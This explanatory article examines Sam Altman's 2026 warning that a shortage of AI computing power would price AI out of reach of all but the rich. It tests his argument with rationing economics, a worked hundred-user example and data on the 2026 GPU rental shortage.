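# Altman's warning that a shortage of AI computing power would leave AI to the rich

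## What Altman said at the BlackRock summit, and his earlier versions of the warning

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 11 March 2026 he told an infrastructure conference in Washington, D.C., that the world may end up with too little computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). In such a shortage, he said, the price could climb until AI "kind of goes to rich people". His remedy was to build so much capacity that AI becomes cheap and never runs short. His claim about who loses in a shortage and his claim about how to fix it are separate, and either could be right without the other.

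Altman had been making versions of this argument since September 2024. He made it again at a summit held by BlackRock, an investor in data centres, in reply to a question about revenue.

### Compute, tokens and meters

"Compute" is the industry's word for the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it sits in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, do most of the computing. Builders measure a data centre by the electricity it can draw, usually in gigawatts for the biggest sites. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

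Altman explained the two main uses of compute, according to Rev's transcript of the talk, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. In training, a huge number of GPUs process a body of data for weeks or months and produce what he called "really just a file of numbers". In inference, the finished model answers a request. He likened training to the 22 years a person spends on an education, and inference to the one second an adult takes to solve a physics problem. A single answer takes little compute, but answering hundreds of millions of people every day takes a great deal and leaves fewer chips for training OpenAI's next model.

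Models read and write text in tokens, which may be short words or parts of longer ones, and AI companies count tokens to measure use. Metered pricing means charging by that count, as a power company charges by the kilowatt-hour, instead of a flat monthly fee. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* lists mid-2026 rates for its model GPT-5.6 Luna of $0.20 per million tokens the customer sends and $1.20 per million the model writes. At those rates, a 2,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer would cost about a sixth of a cent. The same exchange with GPT-5.6 Terra would cost ten times as much.

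### The talk of 11 March 2026

BlackRock, a global asset manager, hosted the Infrastructure Summit with its subsidiary Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP) and the news company Semafor. BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit* (2026) lists speakers including the governor of Michigan, three US senators, the secretary of transportation, the heads of Chevron and of the power company NextEra, and the president of North America's Building Trades Unions. BlackRock told the gathering, which also included investors, that modernising US infrastructure would take roughly $10 trillion. Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced an agreement that day with the building unions on training workers.

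Some pages misdate the talk. Noqta's *Altman Pitches AI as a Metered Utility Like Electricity at BlackRock Summit* (2026), dated 28 May, says Altman spoke "this week". The likely cause is a 25 May post on X that quoted his line about the meter. Tom's Guide reproduced the post in *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* (2026). The caption of the agency photograph at the top of Lichtenberg's *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (2026) has the correct date, and BlackRock gives the same one.

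Adebayo Ogunlesi, who founded and runs GIP, asked the questions. He has sat on OpenAI's board since January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). He also sits on BlackRock's board, as a non-independent director, following BlackRock's purchase of GIP in October 2024 (BlackRock, 2024). In Rev's transcript, he uses "we" for both companies. He asks Altman about the AI "we are developing at OpenAI" and remarks that "we're building our own chip", then a few minutes later says "we at BlackRock".

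The exchange that led to the warning began when Ogunlesi asked where the $110 billion that OpenAI had raised two weeks earlier, with Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners, was going. Altman answered that infrastructure is very expensive, that OpenAI needs a lot of it, and that it has to commit far in advance. So the company spends on data centres before the revenue arrives and tries lines of business, such as advertising, that may not look the most profitable. He attributed this to a belief in abundance. OpenAI wants to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", an old phrase from the energy industry that he conceded "didn't quite work". He also wanted OpenAI to stop "always being capacity constrained", as it already was and expected to remain unless it changed course.

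Ogunlesi then asked Altman to expand on his saying that compute is revenue. Altman said that his business, like every other model provider's, would essentially be selling tokens. Some customers would keep AI running in the background all the time, others would save money by using it only when they needed it, and a few would someday spend billions of dollars on one valuable problem. People would buy intelligence "from us on a meter", as they buy electricity or water, and he expected demand to keep rising.

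The warning followed directly. If OpenAI does not have enough compute, Altman said, "we either can't sell it or the price gets really high", in which case AI "kind of goes to rich people". Or else "society makes a bunch of sort of central planning decisions" about which uses get the limited supply and which do not, and he thought such decisions "almost always go badly". The best answer he could find in the history of capitalism and innovation was "to just flood the market". (Rev's transcript has "impute supply" at one point in this passage. The Blaze's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026) prints the phrase correctly as "compute supply".)

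Altman named three results of a shortage. In the first, OpenAI cannot meet demand, and some willing customers go without. In the second, the price rises until demand falls to match supply, which economists call price rationing, and AI goes to the rich. The third is administrative allocation, which Altman called central planning, where a rule or an official's decision determines who gets the scarce good. He gave no figures and no example of central planning gone wrong. He also didn't say whether "rich people" meant wealthy individuals or companies with large budgets. The eager buyers he described elsewhere in the talk were companies. He recalled that large Indian firms had asked how much capacity they could buy and how long they could reserve it, and had told him he could not leave the room until he agreed.

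Two of Altman's later remarks suggest that flooding the market could partly mean getting more out of each chip, though he did not connect them to the warning. Asked about electricity, he said he was "hoping for a miracle" in how much AI a given amount of power can deliver, to buy time for construction. He had some reason to hope, since he estimated that getting the same answer to a hard problem cost about a thousand times less with GPT-5.4, OpenAI's latest model, than with o1, its first reasoning model, about 16 months earlier. OpenAI was also designing an inference-only chip, and he cared more about making it cheap to run than making it fast.

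In the other passage, on democracy, Altman said that decisions about a technology this consequential do not belong to the handful of companies developing it, and that society has to agree on the rules and limits. This is a little at odds with his dismissal of central planning. One could reconcile the two by letting the public decide what AI may do and the market decide who gets how much of it. Altman did not make that distinction himself, and it would be hard to maintain, because a law that reserved some compute for hospitals would be both democratic rule-making and central planning.

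### What the press kept

Most headlines were about Altman's idea of selling AI on a meter and left out the shortage. Examples are Business Insider's *Sam Altman says AI will eventually be sold like electricity and water* (2026) and International Business Times UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*, whose full headline has AI joining water and the internet as "a Paid Utility". Lichtenberg's article in Fortune led with Altman's remarks on labour and capital and did not mention the warning about the rich. The line under The Blaze's headline did mention the shortage, but it included only one of the three results, that "only the rich will have access" if there is not enough AI to go round.

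The articles themselves were often more complete. The Blaze quoted the passage in full further down. Business Insider gave all three results, with the small change that governments, rather than "society", would decide how to distribute compute. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reduced the choice to charging more or failing to meet demand. The omission matters because, in the missing result, compute is scarce but AI need not go to the rich. Altman thinks society would do a bad job of deciding who gets compute, but he allows that it could happen. Someone who reads only the subheadline would think scarcity can only lead to AI for the wealthy.

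Critics focused on the image of the meter. Gizmodo imagined someone unable to pay an "intelligence bill", pointed out that Altman's interviewer sits on OpenAI's board, and took the word "utility" as a renewed hint at public money. It recalled that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had earlier spoken of a federal "backstop" for the company's data-centre financing, and that Altman had said he expected the government to end up as "the insurer of last resort". Both later retreated from the suggestion. This history is relevant, but the inference is weak because Altman used the comparison with electricity and water in the March talk to describe how customers would pay, and didn't say in that passage who would underwrite construction.

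When the quotation spread again in May, Tom's Guide reported concerns that a few companies would control advanced reasoning and that premium AI could widen the gap between people who can afford it and people who cannot. The second concern is close to Altman's own, but he blamed a shortage of computing power, while his critics thought the business model might be the cause.

### The earlier versions

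Altman (2024) first gave the warning in *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024. He promised shared prosperity on a scale hard to imagine, but wrote that without enough infrastructure, AI would be so scarce that people would fight wars over it, and it would become "mostly a tool for rich people". To avoid this, he wrote, the world had to drive down the cost of compute and make it abundant, which would take a lot of energy and chips. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) reports that he told a reporter on stage the same day that "too cheap to meter" was "not a literal statement, but it's a nice aspiration". The remark helps make sense of the 2026 talk, in which he promised, within about two minutes, both intelligence too cheap to meter and intelligence on a meter.

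An early objection to the essay came from Fast Company Middle East, which thought AI was more likely to concentrate intelligence among "the few who have the resources and skill sets to apply it". If so, cheap compute would not be enough, because the advantage would go to people who know what to do with it and have the money to act on the results.

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* (2025), Altman accepted that technological progress usually improves health and prosperity on average, but added that "increasing equality does not seem technologically determined" and may need new ideas. He suggested a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, though he wrote in the same sentence that relentlessly lowering the cost of intelligence might also work. Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI's benefits may not be widely distributed* (2025) remarked that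 such schemes may be easier to propose than to carry out. Whether a compute budget conflicts with what Altman said about central planning thirteen months later depends on its design. Sharing compute by rule seems at odds with his complaint in Washington about society choosing "this and not that", but an allowance that people could spend on whatever they liked would leave the choice of uses with them.

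Altman made an earlier version of that complaint in *Abundant Intelligence* (2025), which Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman* (2025) excerpted on 23 September 2025, exactly a year after the first essay. He suggested that with ten gigawatts of compute, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to give every student on Earth a personal tutor. With too little compute, he wrote, "we'll have to choose which one to prioritize", and since nobody wants to make that choice, "let's go build". He said he aimed to create a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, which he expected to take years.

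The example makes the choice look harsher than it would be, because data centres can be reused. Ten gigawatts used for work on cancer could later be used for tutoring. A shortage of this kind would delay one of the two goods, which may be terrible for a patient, but it would not force anyone to give up either for ever. The example also doesn't involve the rich, and it leaves the decision to an unspecified "we".

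Altman's 2026 talk combined his earlier warnings. He repeated the 2024 essay's claim that a shortage would leave AI to the rich, and added the missing explanation that prices rise when supply falls short. The hard choice he had described in 2025 became a decision by society, on which he now passed judgment. He no longer mentioned wars and spoke of lost sales instead. His language was also more commercial. In 2024 he wrote about what the world must build to keep AI from becoming a limited resource, while in 2026 he spoke of what people would buy "from us".

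He has since become less sure that the shortage can end. *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*, a Chinese-language report by Li Jia (李佳), covers an interview Altman gave at Stanford in June 2026. He described a huge shortage of compute and argued that demand for intelligence has almost no natural ceiling. If it becomes ten times cheaper, he said, people will use more of it, perhaps with a hundred AI assistants each. By Li's account, he conceded that the shortage will in some sense last as long as AI keeps improving. If that is right, "flood the market" describes a goal to move toward more than one anyone will reach, and the question of who gets AI during a shortage becomes permanent.

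### Who stood to gain

OpenAI has a clear interest in more compute. Two months before the summit, Friar (2026) wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's revenue "directly tracks available compute". Its compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then past $20 billion. Friar believed that more compute would have brought in customers faster. These three yearly totals fit her view but can't confirm it, because they would look much the same if revenue were paying for the compute. She writes that this happens too, with revenue funding the next round of building.

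Altman also described a competitive interest at the summit. He expects the science behind AI to become common knowledge, simple enough to fit on a T-shirt. Companies will then differ, "maybe most of all", he said, in how much infrastructure they have. A company that floods the market with computing power would also own much of that supply.

The hosts were also buying data centers. A group led by GIP agreed in October 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock's GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025). The deal was still pending when Ogunlesi interviewed Altman, and it closed on 21 July 2026 (Aligned Data Centers, 2026). One of the buyers, the AI Infrastructure Partnership, aims to raise $30 billion from investors and, with borrowing, invest up to $100 billion in such projects. BlackRock (2026) gave those figures in August, when it and the partnership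 signed their own agreement with the building unions.

Observers had also questioned Altman's motives in 2024, when OpenAI was closing a funding round of about $6 billion. Axios noted that the round gave him "plenty of incentive" to say how valuable AI could become. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, wondered whether Altman's essay was meant to help OpenAI raise the money.

A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong. A roofer who earns money from leaks may still be right that a roof is leaking. The interests here also conflict. A seller can charge more for scarce goods, and a glut of data centres would reduce what their owners earn. If OpenAI cared only about the price of a token, it should prefer the shortage. It gains from abundance by selling more, and from public goodwill towards the permits and power lines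 that building requires.

The Blaze's subheadline omitted Altman's claim that deciding centrally who gets compute almost always goes badly. That claim most needs outside evidence, because central allocation would let someone other than OpenAI decide whom OpenAI serves. Lost sales and high prices, by contrast, would hurt both OpenAI and its customers.

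## The argument step by step: why a shortage might favour the rich

Altman made his case at the summit in a few spoken sentences. Written out as an argument, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Demand for AI will outgrow the capacity to supply it.
2. Refusals or queues, higher prices, or administrative allocation will then decide who gets it.
3. If sellers raise the price, AI goes to the rich.
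4. If officials or society share it out by rule, they almost always do it badly.
5. So the world should build enough capacity to flood the market.

The argument's first step is a forecast that demand will outgrow capacity. The next two steps are economic claims. One is that a shortage must end in refusals, higher prices or allocation by rule, which is close to a truism. The other is that high prices favour the rich, though this depends on who wants the good and how badly. The claim that officials allocate badly is a political judgement. The conclusion also depends on a second forecast, that builders can get ahead of demand and stay there, which Altman did not defend in that passage.

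The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has put numbers on the first forecast. Zhang (张), in *知名科技博主Dwarkesh Patel：AI模型越智能、算力越值钱*, reports Patel's estimate that revenue at leading AI companies such as Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, is growing tenfold a year while computing capacity grows threefold. For both to continue, the companies must widen their margins, pay more for compute or move chips from training to inference, and Patel expects high prices to shut ordinary users out. But revenue is an imperfect measure of demand because it also depends on price, so part of the tenfold growth may be the price rise that the argument is meant to predict. Tripling the number of chips can also more than triple the work done, if each chip can process more queries than it did last year.

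Computing power cannot be stockpiled for a shortage the way grain can. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) points out that an hour of chip time is lost if nobody uses it. This also makes it expensive to build enough capacity to avoid shortages, because a data centre big enough for the busiest hour is partly idle the rest of the time, and its owner never recovers the cost of that idle time.

Altman's argument doesn't fully address refusals and queues. He gave reasons to dislike high prices and central planning, but about turning customers away he said only that OpenAI "can't sell it". That is a loss for OpenAI, but it need not be worse for people with little money than a high price would be. Private firms quite often keep to their price lists when demand exceeds supply and let customers wait, according to BITRE, an Australian government research bureau. Low-paid people lose less in wages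 for each hour they wait. For that reason, *Queues, Rations, and Market* (Sah, 1987) finds that people on sufficiently low wages do better in a queue than in an open market.

That advantage shrinks once the seller adds a paid fast lane. Corvalan (2025), in *The Distributional Consequences of Paid-Priority Queues*, modelled a provider with a fixed supply that lets people pay to skip a free queue. In this model, the free queue gets slower, high earners gain and low earners lose. People in the middle pay to skip the queue even though they would have preferred a single free one, so their payments don't prove that they like the system. An AI company with free and paid services is somewhat similar, but it may use subscription money to buy more chips, which could shorten both queues.

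### A market of one hundred users

A small example shows how price divides a limited supply among buyers. Suppose a hundred people buy AI from the same supplier. If AI were free, ten affluent buyers would use 20 units each and the other ninety would use 4 each. For every dollar added to the price of a unit, each person uses 0.2 units less. At a price of p dollars a unit, each affluent buyer therefore wants 20 − 0.2p units and each of the others wants 4 − 0.2p. Total demand is 560 − 20p, and the price settles where that equals capacity.

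With a capacity of 460 units, the price is $5 and the ninety get 3 units each, for a total of 270, or 59% of the supply. If capacity is only 260 units, the price is $15 and the ninety get 1 unit each, for a total of 90, or 35%. Everyone has cut back by 2 units, which takes the affluent from 19 units to 17 but costs the others two-thirds of what they had.

Rationing the same 260 units equally would give everyone 2.6. This is very wasteful by one common standard, which adds up what people are willing to pay. An affluent user with 2.6 units would pay $87 for one more, while the last unit is worth only $7 to one of the ninety, so moving units from the ninety to the ten would raise the total. But willingness to pay depends partly on how much money people have. In *Is Efficiency Biased?*, Liscow argues that many policies that count as efficient by this standard systematically give more to the rich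 without making them pay for the larger share.

Now suppose capacity doubles from 260 units to 520, while each affluent user's demand triples to 60 − 0.2p, perhaps because they have begun to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, day and night. The ninety other users stop buying when the price reaches $20. At that price the ten affluent users still want 560 units in total, more than the supply, so the price rises to $40. The ten then buy 52 units each, which uses up the whole supply and leaves the ninety with none, even though capacity has doubled.

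| Affluent demand (each) | Capacity | Price | Each affluent user gets | Each of the ninety gets | Share going to the ninety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 − 0.2p | 460 | $5 | 19 | 3 | 59% |
| 20 − 0.2p | 260 | $15 | 17 | 1 | 35% |
| Equal ration | 260 | none | 2.6 | 2.6 | 90% |
| 60 − 0.2p | 520 | $40 | 52 | 0 | 0% |
| 60 − 0.2p | 660 | $15 | 57 | 1 | 14% |
| 60 − 0.2p | 960 | $0 | 60 | 4 | 38% |

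Affluent demand rose by 400 units at any given price, so capacity also had to rise by 400, to 660, just to hold the price at $15 and leave the ninety with one unit each. Making AI free, the closest this market can get to a flood of supply, would take 960 units. Adding capacity therefore protects the ninety only if it keeps pace with demand from the heaviest users.

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, draws a similar conclusion from a theoretical model of a whole economy. A good becomes abundant when there is spare capacity relative to demand. A lower cost per unit is not enough, because people may use so much more of the good that capacity stays full. Song simulated two cases. In the first, demand is fixed while better technology lets the same machines do more and more, and the extra income that owners earn from scarcity falls almost to zero. In the second, a hard limit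 continues to constrain output, and that income rises by about a third. Something like the second case happens among the hundred users. When capacity doubles and affluent demand triples, total spending on AI rises from $3,900 to $20,800, and much of the increase would be profit for whoever owns the machines.

Exclusion increases in this example only because affluent demand triples. If that demand had stayed the same, a capacity of 520 would have lowered the price to $2 and given the ninety 3.6 units each. Because the numbers are invented, the example shows only that exclusion can increase while capacity grows. How likely that is depends on how fast capacity and affluent demand actually grow.

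The argument also rests on the assumption that the rich buy computing power for their own use. But the richest buyers are AI companies. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. A company that outbids others for chips may then use them to serve millions of people for free, so high chip prices alone don't determine which members of the public get AI.

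### Weitzman's test

People have long disputed whether prices or rationing distribute a good better. Defenders of prices say that people who need a good badly will pay more for it, so a price sorts buyers by need, while a ration gives too much to some people and too little to others. Their opponents say that a price also sorts buyers by income. Weitzman, an economist then at MIT, thought both sides had a point, and in *Is the price system or rationing more effective* (1977) he built a simple model to find out which effect is larger.

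In the model, a person's demand at price p is

x = A − Bλp + ε

where A and B are the same for everyone. The term ε is the person's need, meaning how much more or less they want than others with the same income. The term λ is how much an extra dollar matters to them, which is a lot for a poor person and little for a rich one. On average, ε is 0 and λ is 1. Weitzman's ideal is what each person would buy if all incomes were equal, which comes to an equal share of the supply plus ε. He scores a system by its average squared distance from that ideal, so a lower score is better.

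An equal ration ignores need, and its score is V[ε], the variance of need across the population. A price takes account of need but lets income in too, and its score is B²p²V[λ], where p is the price that clears the market. Prices therefore do better when

V[ε] > B²p²V[λ]

In words, prices win when people's needs differ widely and their incomes don't, and rationing wins when needs are similar and incomes are unequal.

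The formula squares the price, so the better method can change as a shortage gets worse, which Weitzman mentions only in a footnote. Suppose A is 10 and B is 1. Half the people need 2 units more than average and half need 2 fewer. Independently of need, λ is 0.5 for half the people and 1.5 for the rest. The ration scores 4 however much there is to share. With 8 units per person, the price is 2 and the market scores 1, which is better than the ration. With 5 units per person, the price is 5 and the market scores 6.25, so the ration is now better, even though nobody's needs or income have changed. This gives Altman's warning some support, since a price that works tolerably well in a mild shortage can fail in a severe one. It also weakens his case against allocation by rule, because rationing looks best in a severe shortage.

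People's needs for AI seem to differ a lot. A programmer with agents running all day has far more use for it than someone who wants a recipe, which favours allocating it by price. But incomes also differ a lot, which favours rationing. Weitzman rearranged his formula into a test that can be checked against data. Prices do better if demand varies among people with the same income by more than half as much as it varies across the whole population. In the market of a hundred users, everyone with the same income wants the same amount, so the test clearly favours rationing. But suppose the ten heavy users were research hospitals instead of affluent individuals. Their demand curves could be identical, yet the case for letting them outbid everyone else would be much stronger.

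Weitzman's ration is crude, since everyone gets the same amount and no one can resell it, and his ideal concerns one good rather than people's welfare as a whole. He also left out where the buyers' money goes, though he warned that this "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". Sah took it into account. In an open market, the gains from a high price go to the owners of the scarce good, and Sah assumed that the poor own none of it. Of the systems he compared, a ration that people could resell left the poor best off, followed by a ration they could not resell, a queue, and the open market. The rich did best in the open market, provided they owned more of the good than they would consume under the alternatives.

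Sah's tradable ration would give each of the hundred users 2.6 of the 260 units to use or sell. The price stays at about $15. Each of the ninety keeps 1 unit and sells 1.6 for $24. The affluent end up with 17 units each, as they would in an ordinary market, but they have paid the ninety a total of $2,160. The ninety might use some of that money to buy a little more AI, which the example ignores. Altman's "compute budget" would work like this if people could sell what they did not use. It would succeed if the aim were to make the ninety better off, but not if the aim were to have them use more AI. Weitzman made the same point about resale in general, that buyer and seller both gain but the good may not reach those who need it most.

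### Tobin on essential goods

One way to reduce inequality is to give poor people money. According to Dimand (2003), in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality: The Legacy of James Tobin*, the American economist James Tobin, like the free-market economist Milton Friedman, wanted to make cash payments to people on low incomes through a negative income tax. Unlike Friedman, Tobin also wanted "non-market egalitarian distributions of commodities essential to life and citizenship", such as education, food stamps and basic housing.

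Tobin (1970) named this view specific egalitarianism in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*. It holds that society should share certain goods more equally than it shares income. People who accept that only the rich can buy yachts often object when the poor can't see a doctor. Economists tend to find this odd, since a poor person given cash could buy the doctor's visit or something they want more. Defenders of the view reply that the rest of society cares about the visit itself. Citizens of a democracy, for example, have reasons to want every child to learn to read, even if the child's parents would have spent the money on something else.

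The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI is that kind of good. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) treats it as one, describing AI as becoming essential to education, work, health care and civic participation, and concludes that restricting access selectively "lacks moral justification". That is too sweeping, because AI has many uses and not all of them are essential. The model that explains a diagnosis to a patient will also write a hundred versions of an advertisement. Interfluidity's *Price rationing* (2023) distinguishes goods by how much society is harmed when only the wealthy can buy them, which is little for designer handbags and a great deal for food, water or housing. Because some uses of AI are more like handbags, Tobin's reasoning is a good argument for guaranteeing everyone a basic amount of AI, but a poor one for giving everyone as much as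 the heaviest user.

### New supply, and the cost of rationing

Weitzman and Sah both hold supply fixed, but defenders of prices value them mainly because they encourage production. The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, concedes that prices make a scarce good harder to get for people with less money. But it objects that the alternatives treat goods "like manna from heaven", when the way people share out a good affects how much of it they produce. If the price of chip time rises, building more data centres becomes more profitable. Rationing chip time at a low price removes that incentive unless someone else funds the building.

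A famous bet, which *Photons = Tokens* (2026) retells with AI in mind, illustrates the point. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would get cheaper, because high prices lead people to find more or use something else. Ehrlich chose $200 worth of each of five metals. Ten years later the world had over 800 million more people, but the prices of all five had fallen after inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. But if the bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

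Timing matters even more for computing power. *Photons = Tokens* puts the cost of a chip factory at over $20 billion and the lead time at three to five years, and a major copper mine takes 15 to 20 years to go from discovery to production. According to Interfluidity, the case for price rationing is very strong where many firms compete and can quickly produce more. Where a few firms dominate and supply chains have no slack, a surge in demand mostly raises prices. Only a handful of manufacturers make advanced chips, so their industry looks much more like the second kind. High prices may well end an AI shortage eventually, but Altman's warning is about the meantime, when people who can't afford AI could go without it for several years.

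Even when new supply arrives, it may not lower the price enough for poorer buyers. Suppose that, after demand from the rich has tripled, a unit of AI costs $25 to supply. Investors will keep building until the price falls to $25 and then stop, because the next data centre would lose money. The ninety, who buy only below $20, still get nothing. If a unit cost $10, investors would build up to 760 units and the ninety would get 2 each. Cheaper production, through better chips or more efficient models, therefore matters as much as the will to build. The delay in adding supply also helps explain why Altman talks of spending ahead of revenue, since a company that waits for high prices to justify each new site will always add capacity after a shortage has begun.

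The other argument against rationing is that it works badly in practice. Econlib's *Who gains under non-price rationing?* says that American states fought for so long about how to distribute vaccines fairly that the rollout slowed and people died as a result. It argues that under a price system the rich would have gained, "and everyone else as well". BITRE gives examples of favouritism, such as schools that prefer the children of former pupils and import quotas based on past market shares. Rationing also costs money to run, and *Which allocation system is more effective in getting a commodity* (1996), which extends Weitzman's model, finds that the government's distribution costs make a ration without resale less efficient.

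These problems are real, and a government that tried to rank every use of AI would probably face all of them, but they don't justify "almost always". Critics of rationing pick cases where it failed, and Econlib gives no estimate of how much faster a market would have delivered the vaccines. An equal ration, like the compute budget Altman once suggested, also need not require an official to choose between uses. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) accepts that selling AI purely by ability to pay could widen inequality, and that ignoring its cost could make the service unsustainable. It suggests protecting basic access through quotas, subsidies, priority rules or service tiers. All of these can be combined with a price, so Altman's choice between high prices and central planning looks too narrow. The results of such schemes for electricity and public computing are better evidence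 than a general verdict on planning.

### Access and amount

Altman's phrase "it kind of goes to rich people" could mean that only the rich get any AI, or that they get far more of it than everyone else. Among the hundred users, the ninety who aren't affluent get nothing only when the price reaches $20, but they get less than the affluent at every price. With a capacity of 460, each affluent user gets 19 units and each of the others gets 3. If AI is free, they use 20 and 4, or 60 and 4 once affluent demand has tripled. Flooding the market would guarantee that everyone got some AI, but use would still be unequal, and the gap could be wider than before.

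Protecting access can also take much less capacity than closing the gap. In the earlier case where the supplier has 520 units and the ninety have none, it could reserve 90 units for them, about a sixth of the total, and each would have 1. The affluent would go from 52 units each to 43, which is still plenty, and would bid the price of the remaining units up to $85. Dividing all the units equally would take about nine-tenths of the affluent's supply.

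Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, separate three questions about AI agents: whether a person can use one at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. They expect broad access to basic systems and continued inequality in the most valuable uses. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026), a writer who calls himself middle-class and not particularly wealthy, describes his own experience of that inequality. He uses ChatGPT so heavily that when his partner asked what he wanted for Christmas, he thought of more tokens. He can use AI, but not as much as he wants, which is a real frustration but hardly the same problem as having no access.

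How much the gap matters depends partly on how much better expensive AI is. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compared the best models costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens with the best at any price, and found that their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, were converging quickly. If the same is true of other tasks, someone with a small budget can get answers nearly as good as a rich person's. However, the test has a maximum score, so the leading models have less room to stay ahead as they approach it. The test also measures the quality of single answers, so it doesn't capture the advantage the rich get from buying many more of them.

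For many purposes a few good answers are enough. Someone who wants to understand a letter from the tax office loses nothing when a bank runs ten thousand agents. But when people use AI against each other, how well one side does depends on how much AI the other side has. Sharp and colleagues expect agents to bid and negotiate on their users' behalf, and a tenant with one agent may then do worse against a landlord with fifty, even if the tenant's agent is better than anything available a year earlier. They also report that adding more agents of the same kind can bring sharply diminishing returns, which limits the landlord's advantage. Still, making AI cheap for everyone would not be enough to put the two on equal terms if the landlord could still run many more agents.

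## The 2026 shortage of AI chips and memory

AI companies were already struggling to find enough chips when Altman gave his warning in March 2026. The shortage is therefore a fair test of the first half of his argument, that scarcity pushes up the price and the richest buyers get the supply. Rents for AI chips rose by more than a third in five months. But for part of that time many customers could not rent a chip at any posted price, and the buyers who did best had usually signed up for large amounts years ahead. Memory chips were also scarce. They go into phones and home computers as well as data centres, so AI companies were competing for them with the makers of devices for people who may never have bought any AI.

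### How companies rent chips

Companies that need GPUs often rent them from giants such as Amazon or from specialist cloud companies such as Nebius and CoreWeave. They pay by the GPU-hour, meaning the use of one chip for one hour. The usual benchmark for rental prices is the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

A customer can rent GPUs by the hour and stop at any time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that providers usually fix the hourly price and seldom change it, so when demand rises, the chips sell out first and the price goes up later, if at all. Most of the money is in contracts of three months or more, and the renter typically pays about a quarter in advance. Smaller AI companies tend to sign for one to three years. The largest AI developers sign for four or five years, often for 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's newer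 GPUs. Cloud companies like these deals because one sale replaces dozens of smaller ones, and because lenders charge less to finance a data centre if a solid customer has already agreed to pay for it.

The parties negotiate most contracts in private, so the going rate isn't public like a share price, and index makers try to estimate it. For its one-year H100 price, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month, takes the middle half of the prices they report, and checks the result against actual deals. The firm also publishes an hourly index. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the firm collects prices from many providers, rejects implausible jumps, averages the rest with extra weight for the biggest cloud companies, and blends in the survey results.

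The choice of price index matters a great deal in a shortage. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the hourly index slipped from $2.84 to $2.80, while the one-year contract price rose by 38%. SemiAnalysis lists hourly H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, so the nearly flat hourly price was a poor guide to how scarce they were.

Hourly customers in this part of the market therefore saw "sold out" notices before they saw much higher prices, so the first result Altman described, lost sales, came before the second.

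### How far rents rose

Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost between $1.45 and $1.95 an hour in October 2025 and between $2.00 and $2.70 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. The midpoint rose from $1.70 to $2.35. Even the lowest price in March was above the highest in October, so the increase can't be explained by a few buyers paying unusually high prices.

SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage mainly to AI agents, which use far more computing power than a chat does, and to image and video generation. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in a single quarter. High memory prices also hurt supply, as server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen and some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new sites. Others rushed to buy before prices rose again, which made the shortage worse.

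SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the shortage because its services as a broker are more useful when chips are hard to find. It sells data about this market, helps AI developers find chips to rent, and arranges some of the deals that it uses to check its index. The firm also concedes that its contacts are unusually immersed in AI. But other evidence supports its account. *Is AI Computing Power Becoming a Commodity?* (Belt and Thomas, 2026), an article from Boston Consulting Group, puts the price of renting an H100 at $1.96 an hour in late 2025 and $2.64 in April 2026, a rise of 35%.

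Belt and Thomas also give the longer record, which makes the shortage look milder. The H100's rent had peaked at around $8 in early 2024, and the rise to $2.64 by April 2026 made up only about a ninth of the earlier fall. But the H100 was among the best chips available in 2024, and by 2026 Nvidia was selling its newer Blackwell generation. Many analysts had expected the older chip's rent to keep dropping. Instead, the rent for a four-year-old chip rose while better ones were on sale, probably because buyers were taking whatever they could get.

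The 2024 peak also affected renters unequally. In the first quarter of 2024, a one-year contract cost $2.50 to $3.10 an hour in SemiAnalysis' records, while the firm's broader index, which includes hourly rentals, was $5.78. Customers who could not commit for a year probably paid about twice as much as those who could.

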